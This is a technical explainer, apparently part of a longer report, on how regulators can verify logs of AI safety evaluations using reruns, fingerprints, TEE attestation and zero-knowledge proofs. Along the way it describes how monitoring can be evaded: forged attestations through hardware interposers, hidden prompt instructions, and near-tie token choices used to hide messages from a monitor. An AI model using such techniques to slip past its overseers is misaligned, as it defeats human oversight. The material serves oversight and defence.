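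In honest runs on different hardware and software, at most 28 exponents differed. When someone had secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as to always praise tacos, at least 67 exponents differed. The check made no errors in the paper's tests, which also covered swapped models. In the example, it should therefore have a good chance of exposing a hidden instruction to refuse everything doubtful. The fingerprints would take less than 3 kilobytes per run.

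Ong and colleagues acknowledge that slight changes to the prompt or the weights are much harder to detect, and that 8-bit arithmetic looks fairly similar to the 16-bit arithmetic they tested. Karvonen and colleagues say TOPLOC's single fixed threshold misses small changes such as compressed weights. Their own fingerprints, made by randomly mixing all the internal values and then shortening the result, detected 4-bit weights from just two tokens. These fingerprints needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

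Fingerprints of this kind don't show that the model chose the words. If the developer writes a refusal by hand for run 4,217 and feeds it through the real M-1, the internal values will be right for that text and the fingerprint will pass. A monitor that cares about the content of replies, such as a safety regulator, therefore also needs the check with the seed.

Statistical checks also leave a dishonest developer some freedom to alter the output. If 2% of tokens can differ without raising suspicion, the developer could change about six tokens in a 300-token reply, choosing among near-ties to steer the reply or hide a message in it. Cankaya notes that such checks can limit the size of hidden messages but can't rule them out, which makes exact replay better.

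### Disputes between two providers

Two providers can also do the same computation and involve a referee only if they disagree. Suppose a model with 36 layers writes 300 tokens, which takes about 10,800 steps. Each provider commits to a digest of its results after every step. The two agree at the start and disagree at the end, so the referee compares their digests at the halfway point. If these match, the disagreement began in the second half, and otherwise in the first. By repeatedly halving the range, the referee finds the first disputed step after about 14 comparisons. It then recomputes only that step, which needs the weights of a single layer, and sees who was wrong.

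Having two providers run the same job, with a referee to settle disputes, works if at least one provider is honest. If both use the same cheaper model or agree on a false reply, the referee has no dispute to check. Honest providers must also get bit-identical results, or rounding differences will cause disputes. Verde, a system for settling such disputes, therefore fixes the order of additions and uses 32-bit arithmetic. Cankaya reports that this gives identical results on several types of NVIDIA GPU.

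Re-running a logged run suits models with public weights, because many competing companies can run them. It is less useful for a developer's secret model, because the developer would have to either trust another company with the weights or use a second team of its own, which wouldn't be independent.

### How many runs to repeat

The earlier calculation for 50 false records also gives a general formula. Suppose a fraction *f* of the records is false, and a rerun always exposes a false record. If the monitor checks *k* records at random, the chance that all of them are genuine is (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

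*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

With *f* = 1% and *k* = 300, *P* is about 95%, the figure given earlier for network taps. *P* doesn't depend on the size of the log, so 300 checks work as well for a billion records as for a hundred thousand. For a 95% chance of detection, *k* must be about 3/*f*.

The formula assumes that the log is much larger than the sample. In a small log the monitor needs somewhat fewer checks, because it never picks the same record twice.

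| Share of false records | Checks for 95% detection, very large log | Checks for 95% detection, 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 60 |
| 1% | 300 | 295 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 2,600 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 9,500 |

The last row shows the case of a single false record in the example log. If the monitor knows where a developer would be tempted to cheat, it can improve its chances of finding false records by checking there. Suppose all 50 false records are among 500 prompts about biological weapons. A hundred checks within those prompts are almost certain to find at least one false record, compared with a 40% chance for a hundred checks spread over the whole log.

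The formula fails if the developer can predict the sample. For instance, users can check a public service most easily at temperature zero, since they don't need the seed. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could then run the proper model at temperature zero and a worse one at other temperatures. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model partly on untrusted computers and checked their work with TOPLOC. The computers' owners didn't know which outputs the project would check, and lost rewards if an output failed the check.

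With a log, the monitor only needs to draw the sample unpredictably after the developer has committed to the log. If the developer worries that the monitor will choose unfairly, each side can commit to a random number. Both then reveal their numbers and use the hash of the two to select the records. Missing data has to count as a failure, as it does with network taps.

Errors in the check itself also matter. If a rerun exposes a false record only half the time, the monitor needs about twice as many checks. False alarms are a bigger problem. If a statistical check wrongly flags 1% of honest records, then by the same formula an honest developer has a 95% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. The monitor could set a stricter threshold, judge many records together, or use the statistical check only to decide which runs to replay exactly.

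The 300 reruns in the example involve about 307,000 tokens and would cost around a dollar at the few dollars per million tokens that Karvonen and colleagues assume. Emulation on an ordinary processor is also feasible. If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and the emulator is at least ten times slower than normal arithmetic, as Cankaya assumes, one large server processor would need about ten hours for the 300 runs, or longer if the emulator is less efficient. Rebuilding the software and protecting the weights would probably cost much more than the reruns.

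### Who can hold the weights

All of these checks require someone other than the developer to run the model. Anyone can do this if the weights are public, but if they are secret, there are three main options.

**A trusted auditor.** The developer could give an independent auditor a copy of the weights or let it rerun the sample on the developer's premises. An extra copy increases the risk of theft. Using the developer's computers avoids that risk, but the auditor can't be sure what they are running. A dishonest developer could set them to return the logged replies without rerunning the model. Either arrangement may be good enough for a company and its national regulator.

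Rival countries would need a stricter setup, such as the sealed computers in the network-tap proposal. Cankaya recommends at least three separate sets of these computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Together they might take up only three server racks.

Each side would probably still need ordinary AI chips to rerun large models, and might not trust them. Cankaya proposes connecting such a chip to a much simpler computer that the side trusts. The simple computer sends the chip the logged input but not the logged reply, then compares the chip's output with that reply. The chip can't pass by copying the logged reply, provided it has no other access to the log. A malicious chip could still leak one bit of information each time it fails on purpose, so the two sides have to agree on how many failures to allow.

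If the developer has placed the weights in escrow for later release, the public will eventually be able to repeat the runs. By then the original GPUs may be hard to find, which makes an accurate emulator and an archived copy of the software more useful. The developer must also have logged the seeds and batch sizes during the original runs, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them years later.

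## Hardware attestation: which program a machine loaded

A monitor can repeat a logged run only if someone other than the developer can run the model. With hardware attestation, the weights can stay on the developer's machine. The developer runs the evaluation on a chip that signs a statement identifying the program it loaded, and the monitor checks that statement instead of repeating the run.

The program runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares a TEE to a small, encrypted computer inside a computer. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and stops other software on the machine from reading or changing it. That software includes the hypervisor, the program that divides a server into virtual machines. Early TEEs protected a single program and had little memory. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP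 and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, protect a whole virtual machine.

### Measuring and signing

The machine hashes each piece of software as it loads and combines the results into a measurement. In simplified form, it starts with a register set to zero and computes

- *m*1 = *H*(0, digest of the firmware)
- *m*2 = *H*(*m*1, digest of the operating system)
- *m*3 = *H*(*m*2, digest of the harness)

This is a hash chain, so software that loads later can add to it but can't remove its own entry.

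For the example evaluation, attestation would go as follows:

1. The machine loads the software and computes the measurement.
2. The harness creates a signing key inside the TEE, and the secret half never leaves.
3. The regulator sends a fresh random value.
4. The harness hashes its public key together with the random value and passes the result to the chip.
5. The chip signs this hash and the measurement, using a key that the chip maker has certified. The statement also shows the firmware version and whether debug mode is on.
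6. The regulator checks the signature and the chip maker's certificate, recomputes the hash, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

The random value prevents the developer from reusing an old attestation. Including the public key in the signed statement prevents the developer from showing a genuine attestation from one machine while signing the records on another.

The regulator computes the expected measurement by hashing the pinned build's files in the same order as the machine. If it can also rebuild those files from source, it knows which code the measurement corresponds to. Otherwise it learns only that the machine loaded the same unknown program each time.

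The weights are usually too large to include in the measured software, so the harness loads them afterwards, hashes them and signs the digest. The regulator can rely on that digest only because it has read the harness's code and seen that the code hashes the weights.

### Adding a GPU

A language model runs mostly on a GPU, which has its own memory and firmware that the main processor's attestation doesn't cover. Some GPUs, beginning with NVIDIA's H100, have a confidential mode that blocks outside access to their memory and encrypts the data they exchange with the TEE.

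The harness also requests a signed statement from the GPU, again with a fresh random value. It checks NVIDIA's certificate, the firmware and the mode, and sends the weights over the encrypted link only if all three pass. The regulator can check the GPU's statement too, but should also confirm that the harness stops when the check fails, since two separate statements don't show that the two chips worked together. Removing the check from the harness would change the measurement.

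### A receipt for run 4,217

The developer doesn't need a new attestation for each of the 10,000 runs. The harness can attest once, when it starts, and then sign a receipt for each run with the attested key. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a format for such receipts. It is another individual Internet-Draft, and expires in January 2027 unless the author renews it. For run 4,217, the main fields would be:

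```
issued at           2026-12-01 10:15:30
receipt ID          16 random bytes
monitor's value     9f2c…
model               M-1
model hash          sha256:b8c3…
request hash        sha256:5e1c…
response hash       sha256:c07a…
attestation hash    sha256:77d0…
measurements        sha384:1be6…, sha384:a94f…, sha384:03d8…
sequence number     4217
```

A receipt is typically under a kilobyte, so the whole evaluation would add less than 10 MB.

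A valid signature on the receipt doesn't show that a TEE was involved. The regulator must also obtain the attestation whose hash is in the receipt, verify it, and confirm that it contains the public key that signed the receipt. The measurements in the receipt and the attestation must match byte for byte. The regulator then rejects any machine with debug mode on or outdated firmware. Tsyrulnikov says anyone who skips these steps has only a signed log and must not present it as evidence of a TEE.

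In Intel TDX, the compulsory measurements cover the platform, but those that identify the application can be in optional fields. A dishonest developer could therefore omit the measurement of an altered harness and still produce a well-formed receipt. Tsyrulnikov requires the monitor to decide which measurements it needs and to reject receipts that lack them.

The format has other gaps for a safety evaluation. It has no field for the score, and monitors must reject receipts with extra fields. The attested key is allowed to sign only these receipts, so the harness would need a second attested key to sign "pass" or "fail". The draft also omits GPU attestation, and a receipt from a machine with an H100 must not be presented as evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode. The draft permits only Ed25519 signatures, which is a poor choice after the warnings of December 2026.

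### What the monitor has to infer

If the developer writes the reply to run 4,217 by hand, it can't get a receipt for that text from the genuine harness, which signs only what the model returns. Changing the harness would change the measurement. If the developer swaps in a cheaper model, the weights digest will be different. The regulator catches either substitution without running the model.

However, the chip's statement shows only that the machine loaded a certain program. The regulator infers from this that the program kept running unaltered, that it does what its source code appears to do, and that the hardware kept everyone else out. If any of these inferences is wrong, the receipt can be false even though every signature is valid. Tsyrulnikov writes that the request and response hashes do not prove that the response is the model's output for that request. A zero-knowledge proof, by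 contrast, concerns the computation itself and needs no trusted chip.

Attestation is also weak evidence of coverage. A receipt's sequence number resets whenever the program restarts, and missing numbers don't make a receipt invalid. Receipts therefore don't rule out repeat evaluations in other sealed sessions or invented search results, the two gaps described in the first section.

### Whom the monitor has to trust

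Attestation lets the monitor rely less on the producer's word, but it adds other people whose work has to be sound.

| Party | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Chip maker | It certifies a false key, loses control of a real one, or designs a flawed chip |
| Firmware authors | A bug lets the host computer alter the TEE's memory |
| Authors of the attested software | A bug lets someone take over the program after it has loaded |
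| Reviewers of that software | They miss the bug, or a deliberate backdoor |
| Anyone with physical access | They tamper with the hardware or extract its signing key |

Amazon fills two of these roles for Nitro Enclaves, because it both supplies the hardware and runs the data centres. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makers' TEEs, so that each reader can choose which to trust. A producer would then have to break all of them to deceive a reader who requires every result to agree. But a single broken TEE could leak the weights or the test questions.

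Physical access to the machine is the hardest problem for run logs. Cloud customers use TEEs to protect their data from a company that normally has little reason to attack them. In the example, however, the developer under investigation owns the machine, chooses who enters the building, and can work on the hardware for months before the regulator sends its first random value. Seals, cameras and inspections could help, as with network taps, but they cost money and require trusting more people.

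Attestation doesn't normally show where a machine is, either. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a network connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. A producer that has compromised one chip could therefore use it to stand in for many uncompromised ones, unless the monitor keeps a list of the individual chips it accepts.

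The regulator could instead require the developer to use a cloud company that neither of them controls. It would then need evidence that the machine is in that company's data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google Cloud's attestation gave no real evidence of this for Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. One response is Proof of Cloud, in which independent witnesses confirm where a machine is.

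### Published attacks on the hardware

Researchers have broken the main TEEs repeatedly since 2025. Several attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board inserted between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM altered data on servers with an older type of memory. WireTap extracted the attestation key from Intel's older SGX, and TEE.fail then extracted attestation keys from servers with current memory.

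*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes the attack most relevant to run logs, which uses an interposer built from $159 of parts. The attack works because the processor can confirm that its memory is encrypted but not that the contents are up to date. On Intel TDX, someone who controls the server, such as a dishonest developer, can load their own program and give it the measurement of a trusted one. The chip then signs the false measurement, and the program passes attestation. Intel offers a stronger memory-protection mode that blocks some of the paper's other attacks, but not this one.

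The attacker needs one brief visit to install the board. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre staff, tampering during delivery and government compulsion as possible ways to get physical access to the server. A producer that owns the server already has that access.

Some attacks require no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP that lets a malicious host read and change protected memory or forge valid attestations. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers both Mior and Skyfall, another attack that exposes data in AMD's TEEs. When a chip maker can fix such a flaw with new firmware, the monitor can refuse attestations from older versions, but logs from before the fix remain in doubt.

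Intel and AMD said the physical attacks of 2025 were outside the scope of what their products protect against, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. This limit may be reasonable for a cloud service with guarded buildings, but it excludes attacks by a producer that holds the machine. Companies that run AI models in TEEs have reacted differently. Phala, one of them, said that once someone has extracted the attestation keys, "trust collapses". It responded to WireTap by moving from SGX to TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode. The move avoided WireTap, but DDRop later forged a TDX measurement.

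### Two incidents in November 2026

Two recent break-ins at companies that sell AI services in TEEs didn't involve broken chips at all.

The first came to light when researchers at the cybersecurity company Dragos put fake passwords and unique web links into about two million prompts and watched for anyone who used them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reported that attackers had been stealing data from three AI providers for months, and that none knew until the researchers told them. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many providers, removed three providers. It did not name them, but its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) links to an incident report from Phala.

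Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, identifies Phala as apparently one of the three. Phala runs models only in TEEs and uses attestation as evidence that it keeps its promise not to store prompts. But the server the attackers reached was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so customers' requests didn't get that protection. The attackers also broke into a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller writes that a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft, and that an outside developer, Steve Phillips, had already reported similar problems with Phala's bypass mode.

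The incident shows that a run log needs a valid attestation behind each record, not just a company's claim to use TEEs. The monitor has to reject records without one and check that the attested code has no bypass setting. Miller's account doesn't involve forgery, so the incident isn't evidence that someone can forge an attestation.

The second incident, at NEAR AI, is more troubling because the attacker ran code inside the protected environment. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker used a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models. On November 8, the attacker could have read requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them. The attacker also downloaded account details of about 100 users from another system, and data from 18 AI agents that were not in a TEE.

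NEAR AI acknowledged that confidential computing does not protect against flaws in the software running inside it. The measurement covers only what the machine loaded, so an attestation can still match the published build after an intruder has taken over. In the example evaluation, the intruder might be able to use the harness's key to sign false receipts. The developer could also do this itself, by choosing a version of a program with a flaw that only the developer knew about, and later blame an unknown hacker.

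Public code helped outsiders find part of the problem. Teemoon, which makes a phone app for NEAR AI, had reviewed dozens of the company's software images since July. By September, it had noted that some administrative functions needed no password and that only one other program blocked outside requests to them. It missed the two other flaws that the attacker combined. Attestation let the reviewers know which code to read, but nobody acted on their warning in time.

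Miller found the same pattern at Venice, a service that resells NEAR AI's and Phala's models. A researcher reported a weakness that would let someone inside Venice read customers' supposedly encrypted answers. Four volunteer reviews of the relevant code since March, including one by Miller, had missed it. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this whole family of software, from 2025. A regulator that relies on attested code should probably pay for its own review and repeat it whenever the build identity changes.

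### An evaluation inside a TEE

Schnabl and colleagues built a system for safety tests in which the developer wants to keep its weights secret and the auditor wants to keep its questions secret. A TEE creates a fresh encryption key and attests to it. The developer uses that key to encrypt the model, and the auditor uses it to encrypt the test program and questions. The TEE decrypts everything, runs the test and produces a single result. It then signs a statement containing the result and the digests of the model, test program and questions, and publishes the statement in a public log. Customers who later use the model in another TEE can confirm that its digest matches the tested model's.

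This arrangement also makes repeated attempts harder to hide. The auditor encrypts its questions for one session of one TEE, so the developer can't start again without asking the auditor for them again. As long as the TEE is sound, the auditor can count the attempts. But the regulator gets only the overall result, and would need the transcripts to judge whether the passes are meaningful.

The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors without a GPU. It ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

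| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TEE, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No TEE, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No TEE, eight cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No TEE, one L40S GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

The TEE itself slowed the model by only about 10%, but it more than doubled the cost because the developer had to rent a larger machine and leave part of it for the host system. The lack of a GPU raised the cost far more, making the TEE setup 48 times as expensive as the GPU. At these rates, generating the three million reply tokens in the example evaluation would take 19 days and cost $174 on one TEE, compared with four hours and $3.60 on the GPU.

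The TEE also had too little memory for the full model, so it ran a copy with weights compressed to four bits. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the compressed copy scored 51.4% and the full model 58.9%. A TEE can attest that it made the copy from the original weights, but this doesn't show the original would behave the same way in a safety test.

A GPU with a confidential mode removes most of this overhead. Zhu and colleagues, some of them at Phala, reported in 2024 that the H100's confidential mode slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%, and large models hardly at all. That is much lower than the fivefold overhead that Schnabl and colleagues guessed might be achievable. The GPU computes at nearly full speed, and most of the delay comes from encrypting data on its way in and out. A 7% slowdown would add about 25 cents to a $3.60 evaluation.

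Developers may also soon build this infrastructure for other reasons. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, which uses the same kind of hardware to protect customers' prompts. A developer that already serves its models this way could produce attested evaluation logs with little extra computation. It would still have to show its code to a reviewer and let someone else guard the machines.

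## How a zero-knowledge proof of a computation works

With a zero-knowledge proof, the monitor doesn't have to trust a chip that the developer owns. The developer runs the model on any hardware and produces a file containing the proof. The monitor checks the file with its own software and never sees the weights. Cryptographers call the developer the prover and the monitor the verifier.

For run 4,217, the developer would prove the claim "I know weights that match this commitment and, with this input, produce this output." The regulator sees the commitment, the prompt, the settings and the reply. The weights and the billions of intermediate numbers the model computes stay private.

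*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a system for proving what a language model wrote, defines this claim more exactly. The seed is a hash of the commitment, the prompt, the settings and a random value from the monitor, so the producer can't choose it. The claim also includes the condition that the model stopped where it should have. Otherwise a producer could cut a genuine reply off just before the alarming part and still pass the check. If the developer secretly puts an instruction in front of the prompt, its proof is for a different input and the regulator rejects it. The regulator must get the commitment from a published source, such as a witnessed log, because a producer that could pick a new commitment for each proof could also pick a new model.

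### Three guarantees

A zero-knowledge proof system has three properties:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier accepts.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, no prover with realistic computing power can make the verifier accept, except with negligible probability.
- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. Formally, a program without the weights could produce a convincing imitation of everything the verifier sees.

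Soundness protects the monitor, and zero knowledge protects the producer's secrets. Completeness mainly protects an honest producer from false accusations, but it also helps the monitor, because a failed proof then means something went wrong.

The claim includes the words "I know" because, in principle, a vast number of different weights match any commitment, and for almost any reply, some of them would produce it. Proving only that such weights exist would therefore show little. Proof systems for this purpose meet a stronger form of soundness, in which a prover that passes must possess matching weights. Because the commitment is binding, these must be the ones the developer committed to.

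A system can have the first two properties without the third. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) that people in the cryptocurrency industry often say "ZK" when they mean only that a proof is short. A developer with secret weights should check whether the system it is buying is zero-knowledge or only produces short proofs.

### Freivalds' check

Most of the work in running a language model is matrix multiplication, and it is much easier to check a product than to compute one. The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple test in the 1970s. To check that *AB* = *C*, the monitor picks a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. For example:

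```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |    r = |  1 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  50 |        | 10 |
```

- *Br* = (5 + 60, 7 + 80) = (65, 87)
- *A*(*Br*) = (65 + 174, 195 + 348) = (239, 543)
- *Cr* = (19 + 220, 43 + 500) = (239, 543)

The results match. If the producer had written 51 instead of 50 in *C*, *Cr* would be (239, 553) and the test would fail.

The test saves no multiplications on matrices this small. But for two matrices with 5,120 rows and columns, the ordinary method needs 134 billion multiplications and the test needs 79 million.

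A wrong *C* can still pass. If its top row were (29, 21), the first entry of *Cr* would still be 29 + 210 = 239, because the two errors cancel for this *r*. A producer that knew *r* in advance could arrange this, so the monitor has to choose *r* after the producer has committed to *C*.

Proof systems do this arithmetic in a finite field. The simplest kind is the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is prime and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by *p*. Suppose one row of *C* has errors *d*1, *d*2 and so on, and *dj* isn't zero. The test misses these errors only if *d*1*r*1 + *d*2*r*2 + … = 0. Whatever the other entries of *r* are, exactly one value of *rj* makes this sum zero, and the monitor picks that value with probability 1/*p*. A false product therefore passes with probability at most 1/*p*. With Solberg's prime, 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, that is about one in two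 billion.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses a closely related test that combines all the entries of a matrix using powers of one random number, *z*. When a matrix with 1,023 rows of 5,120 numbers is multiplied by a square weight matrix, this reduces the number of constraints in the proof from roughly 27 billion to 31 million.

### Sumcheck

Freivalds' check requires the monitor to read all of *B*, which here would be the secret weights. With the sumcheck protocol, published by Carsten Lund and colleagues in 1992, the monitor needs only a single number derived from the weights.

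Suppose a model multiplies each number in the input (1, 2, 3, 4) by the matching weight in (5, 6, 7, 8) and adds the products. The producer claims that the total is 5 + 12 + 21 + 32 = 70. The monitor knows the input but has only a commitment to the weights.

The two sides first turn each list into a formula. They label the four positions (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The input is then *a*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + *y*, and the weights are *b*(*x*, *y*) = 5 + 2*x* + *y*. Any list has a formula like this, though most also need a term in *xy*. The formulas also have values outside the list, at points such as (3,5), and the protocol uses these to expose errors:

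1. The producer adds up *a* × *b* over *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, leaving *x* open, and sends 17 + 28*x* + 8*x*². The monitor checks that the values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which are 17 and 53, add up to 70.
2. The monitor picks a random *x*, say 3. The polynomial gives 173, so the producer must now show that *a*(3, *y*) × *b*(3, *y*) adds up to 173.
3. The producer sends 77 + 18*y* + *y*². Its values at 0 and 1 are 77 and 96, which add up to 173.
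4. The monitor picks a random *y*, say 5. The polynomial gives 192.
5. The monitor computes *a*(3,5) = 12 from the input. The producer opens the commitment to show that *b*(3,5) = 16. Since 12 × 16 = 192, the monitor accepts.

If the producer claims 71, the true polynomial would fail the first check, so the producer sends a false one, such as 17 + 29*x* + 8*x*². At *x* = 3 this gives 176 instead of 173, so the producer must defend another false total in the next round. It escapes detection only if the monitor happens to pick a point where the true and false polynomials agree, which here is only *x* = 0. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so the producer's chance of escaping detection is at most *d*/*p* in each round and *nd*/*p* over *n* rounds. In the example, *n* and *d* are both 2, so the chance is at most 4/*p*, or about one in 530 million.

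A sum over 2^*n* terms takes *n* rounds, so a billion terms take about 30. The producer must still go through all the terms in the first round, half as many in the second, and so on. A single sumcheck can also cover a whole matrix product. The monitor evaluates the formula for *C* at a random point, and the result depends on every entry of *C*, much as *Cr* does in Freivalds' check.

### Opening the commitment to the weights

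In the last step of the example, the producer must show that *b*(3,5) = 16 for the weights it committed to. If the commitment were a plain SHA-256 digest, the producer would have to reveal the whole file to show this. Proof systems instead use a polynomial commitment, which lets the producer prove the formula's value at any single point.

One type uses hashes. The producer encodes the weights with a Reed–Solomon code, which turns *n* numbers into 2*n* numbers so that the encodings of any two different lists differ in more than half their positions. The producer then puts the encoded numbers in a Merkle tree and publishes the root.

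To open the value at (3,5), the producer folds the list in half once for each variable. Folding *u* and *v* at *x* gives (1 − *x*)*u* + *xv*:

- At *x* = 3, (5, 6) and (7, 8) fold into (−10 + 21, −12 + 24) = (11, 12).
- At *y* = 5, 11 and 12 fold into −44 + 60 = 16.

The producer folds the encoded list in the same way and commits to each result. The monitor asks for values at random positions, with Merkle inclusion proofs, and checks that each folded value follows from the ones before it. Because of the encoding, a false result must disagree with the committed weights at many positions, so a modest number of checks will almost certainly find one. Solberg uses 153 positions.

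The developer computes this commitment once for each model and uses it in every proof. It differs from the manifest's digest of the weights file, so the manifest should list both. Anyone can recompute Solberg's commitment from public weights. If the weights are secret, an evaluator with access has to confirm that the commitment and the digest refer to the same model.

Each value the producer opens gives the monitor an equation about the weights. In the example, the monitor learns that 8*w*1 − 10*w*2 − 12*w*3 + 15*w*4 = 16, and four proofs at different points would normally be enough to work out all four weights. Sable reveals weights in this way because it is not zero-knowledge. By Solberg's formula, 10,000 proofs would reveal about 31% of the encoded weights. After about 19,000 proofs, a reader would have half of them and could compute the rest. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for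 models whose weights are already public.

A zero-knowledge system mixes in random numbers. The producer adds some to each list before encoding it, so that the opened values look random. To mask its sumcheck messages, the producer also commits to a random polynomial *s*, the monitor picks a random number *c*, and they run the protocol on *a* × *b* + *cs*. Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, puts the extra work for masking at about 3% for a tool from the company Succinct.

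Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. FlashProve hides the weights, but Solberg notes that one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) avoids such a limit by using fresh random numbers in each proof.

### Layers and lookup tables

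A language model runs its input through dozens of layers in sequence. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed how to chain sumchecks through a layered computation, in a method called GKR after their initials. The proof starts from the reply and works backwards. Each sumcheck turns a claim about a layer's output into a claim about its weights and a claim about its input, which is the previous layer's output. The only claims left at the end are about the prompt, which the monitor can check itself, and about committed values, which the producer opens.

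Sumcheck works well for additions and multiplications but poorly for some other steps, such as softmax, which uses exponentials to turn a list of scores into positive proportions that add up to one. For these steps, the two sides agree on a table of inputs and rounded outputs, and the producer proves that every pair it used is in the table.

Solberg does this with a method called LogUp. Suppose the table contains 2, 3 and 5, and the model used 2, 2 and 5. The producer commits to how often it used each entry, and the monitor checks at a random *Z* that

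1/(*Z* − 2) + 1/(*Z* − 2) + 1/(*Z* − 5) = 2/(*Z* − 2) + 0/(*Z* − 3) + 1/(*Z* − 5).

If the producer had used 4, the left side would include 1/(*Z* − 4), and no set of counts could make the two sides equal except at a few unlucky values of *Z*. To look up a pair, the producer first merges it into one number, input + *β* × output, where *β* is also chosen at random. A chain of sumchecks adds up the fractions, so the monitor never sees the list of values.

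The method fails if there are too many lookups, because *p* copies of 1/(*Z* − 4) add up to zero in the field. A producer could then hide a false value by using it *p* times. One of Solberg's tests, with 16,384 tokens, needed about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times *p*. Sable therefore splits lookups into groups of about a billion and keeps separate counts for each group.

The producer also uses tables to prove that values were rounded correctly. To show that 1,234 ÷ 16 rounds to 77, the producer calculates 1,234 + 8 − 16 × 77 = 10 and shows that 10 is in a table of the numbers from 0 to 15. The designer also has to rule out wraparound. If *p* were 97, 100 and 3 would be the same number, and a producer could swap one for the other unless the proof restricted every value to less than 97.

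Large tables are impractical, so some systems approximate. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses 16-bit tables for softmax and two other steps, and Wang found that they barely changed how well the models predicted text. It can also prove selected layers instead of the whole model, but full soundness requires checking every layer.

### Replacing the monitor's questions with hashes

So far the monitor has had to be online to pick the random numbers. A third party would also have no reason to trust a record of the exchange, because the producer and monitor could have agreed on the numbers beforehand.

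Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published a solution in 1986. The producer computes each random number by hashing the claim and everything it has sent so far. In the sumcheck example, the first random value of *x* would be the hash of the commitment, the input, the claimed total of 70 and the polynomial 17 + 28*x* + 8*x*². If the producer changes the total or the polynomial, it gets a different *x* that it couldn't have predicted. Anyone can recompute the hashes, so the developer can store the proof with the record of run 4,217, and a regulator or court can check it years later without the developer's help.

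The hash must cover the whole claim, including the prompt and the reply. If it leaves something out, the producer may be able to adjust that part after seeing the random numbers.

A producer can also change its messages slightly and hash them again until it gets a random number that lets a false claim pass. A one-in-530-million chance is far too high, because a single GPU could make that many attempts in seconds. Solberg draws the random numbers for sumcheck from a larger field with about 2^124 elements. The chance that a false claim passes is about 2^−103 per attempt. This figure includes the protection from a built-in puzzle that takes about a billion hashes to solve. Even after 2^60 attempts, a dishonest producer's chance of success would be at most one in nine trillion.

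### Setup, proof size and quantum computers

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that designers can choose the interactive part of a proof, such as sumcheck, largely independently of the commitment scheme. The commitment scheme mostly determines how large the proofs are, whether the system needs a secret setup, and whether a quantum computer could forge proofs.

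| Family | Secret setup | Proof size | Forgeable with a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | One for each program | About 200 bytes | Yes |
| PLONK with KZG commitments | One for many programs | About 1 kB | Yes |
| Sumcheck with elliptic-curve commitments | One with KZG, none with Hyrax | 0.2–18 MB for language models | Yes |
| Sumcheck with hash-based commitments | None | 19–500 MB for language models | No known way |
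| Lattice-based | Usually none | Varies, still experimental | No known way |

The proof sizes for language models come from different models and inputs. Xia and colleagues made a fairer comparison by proving the same piece of a model with each type of commitment. The hash-based proof was about seven times as large as the elliptic-curve proofs but took a third less time to make.

KZG commitments need public parameters computed from a secret number, and anyone who keeps that number can forge proofs. Projects usually hold a ceremony in which many people contribute to the secret, which is safe as long as one of them deletes their part. The prototype in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) generated its own parameters, which is fine for measuring speed but gives no security against whoever generated them. A regulator should never accept parameters that the developer made alone.

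A regulator that may need a log for decades should prefer hash-based proofs, even though they are larger. The warnings of December 2026 strengthen the case for them, because many proof systems use elliptic curves similar to Ed25519's.

A producer can shrink a large proof by making a second, smaller proof that the first one passes verification. This technique is called recursion, and Wang's 2025 system uses it throughout. The system proves small segments of each matrix, then merges the proofs in pairs until a single proof covers the whole model.

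### One layer from start to finish

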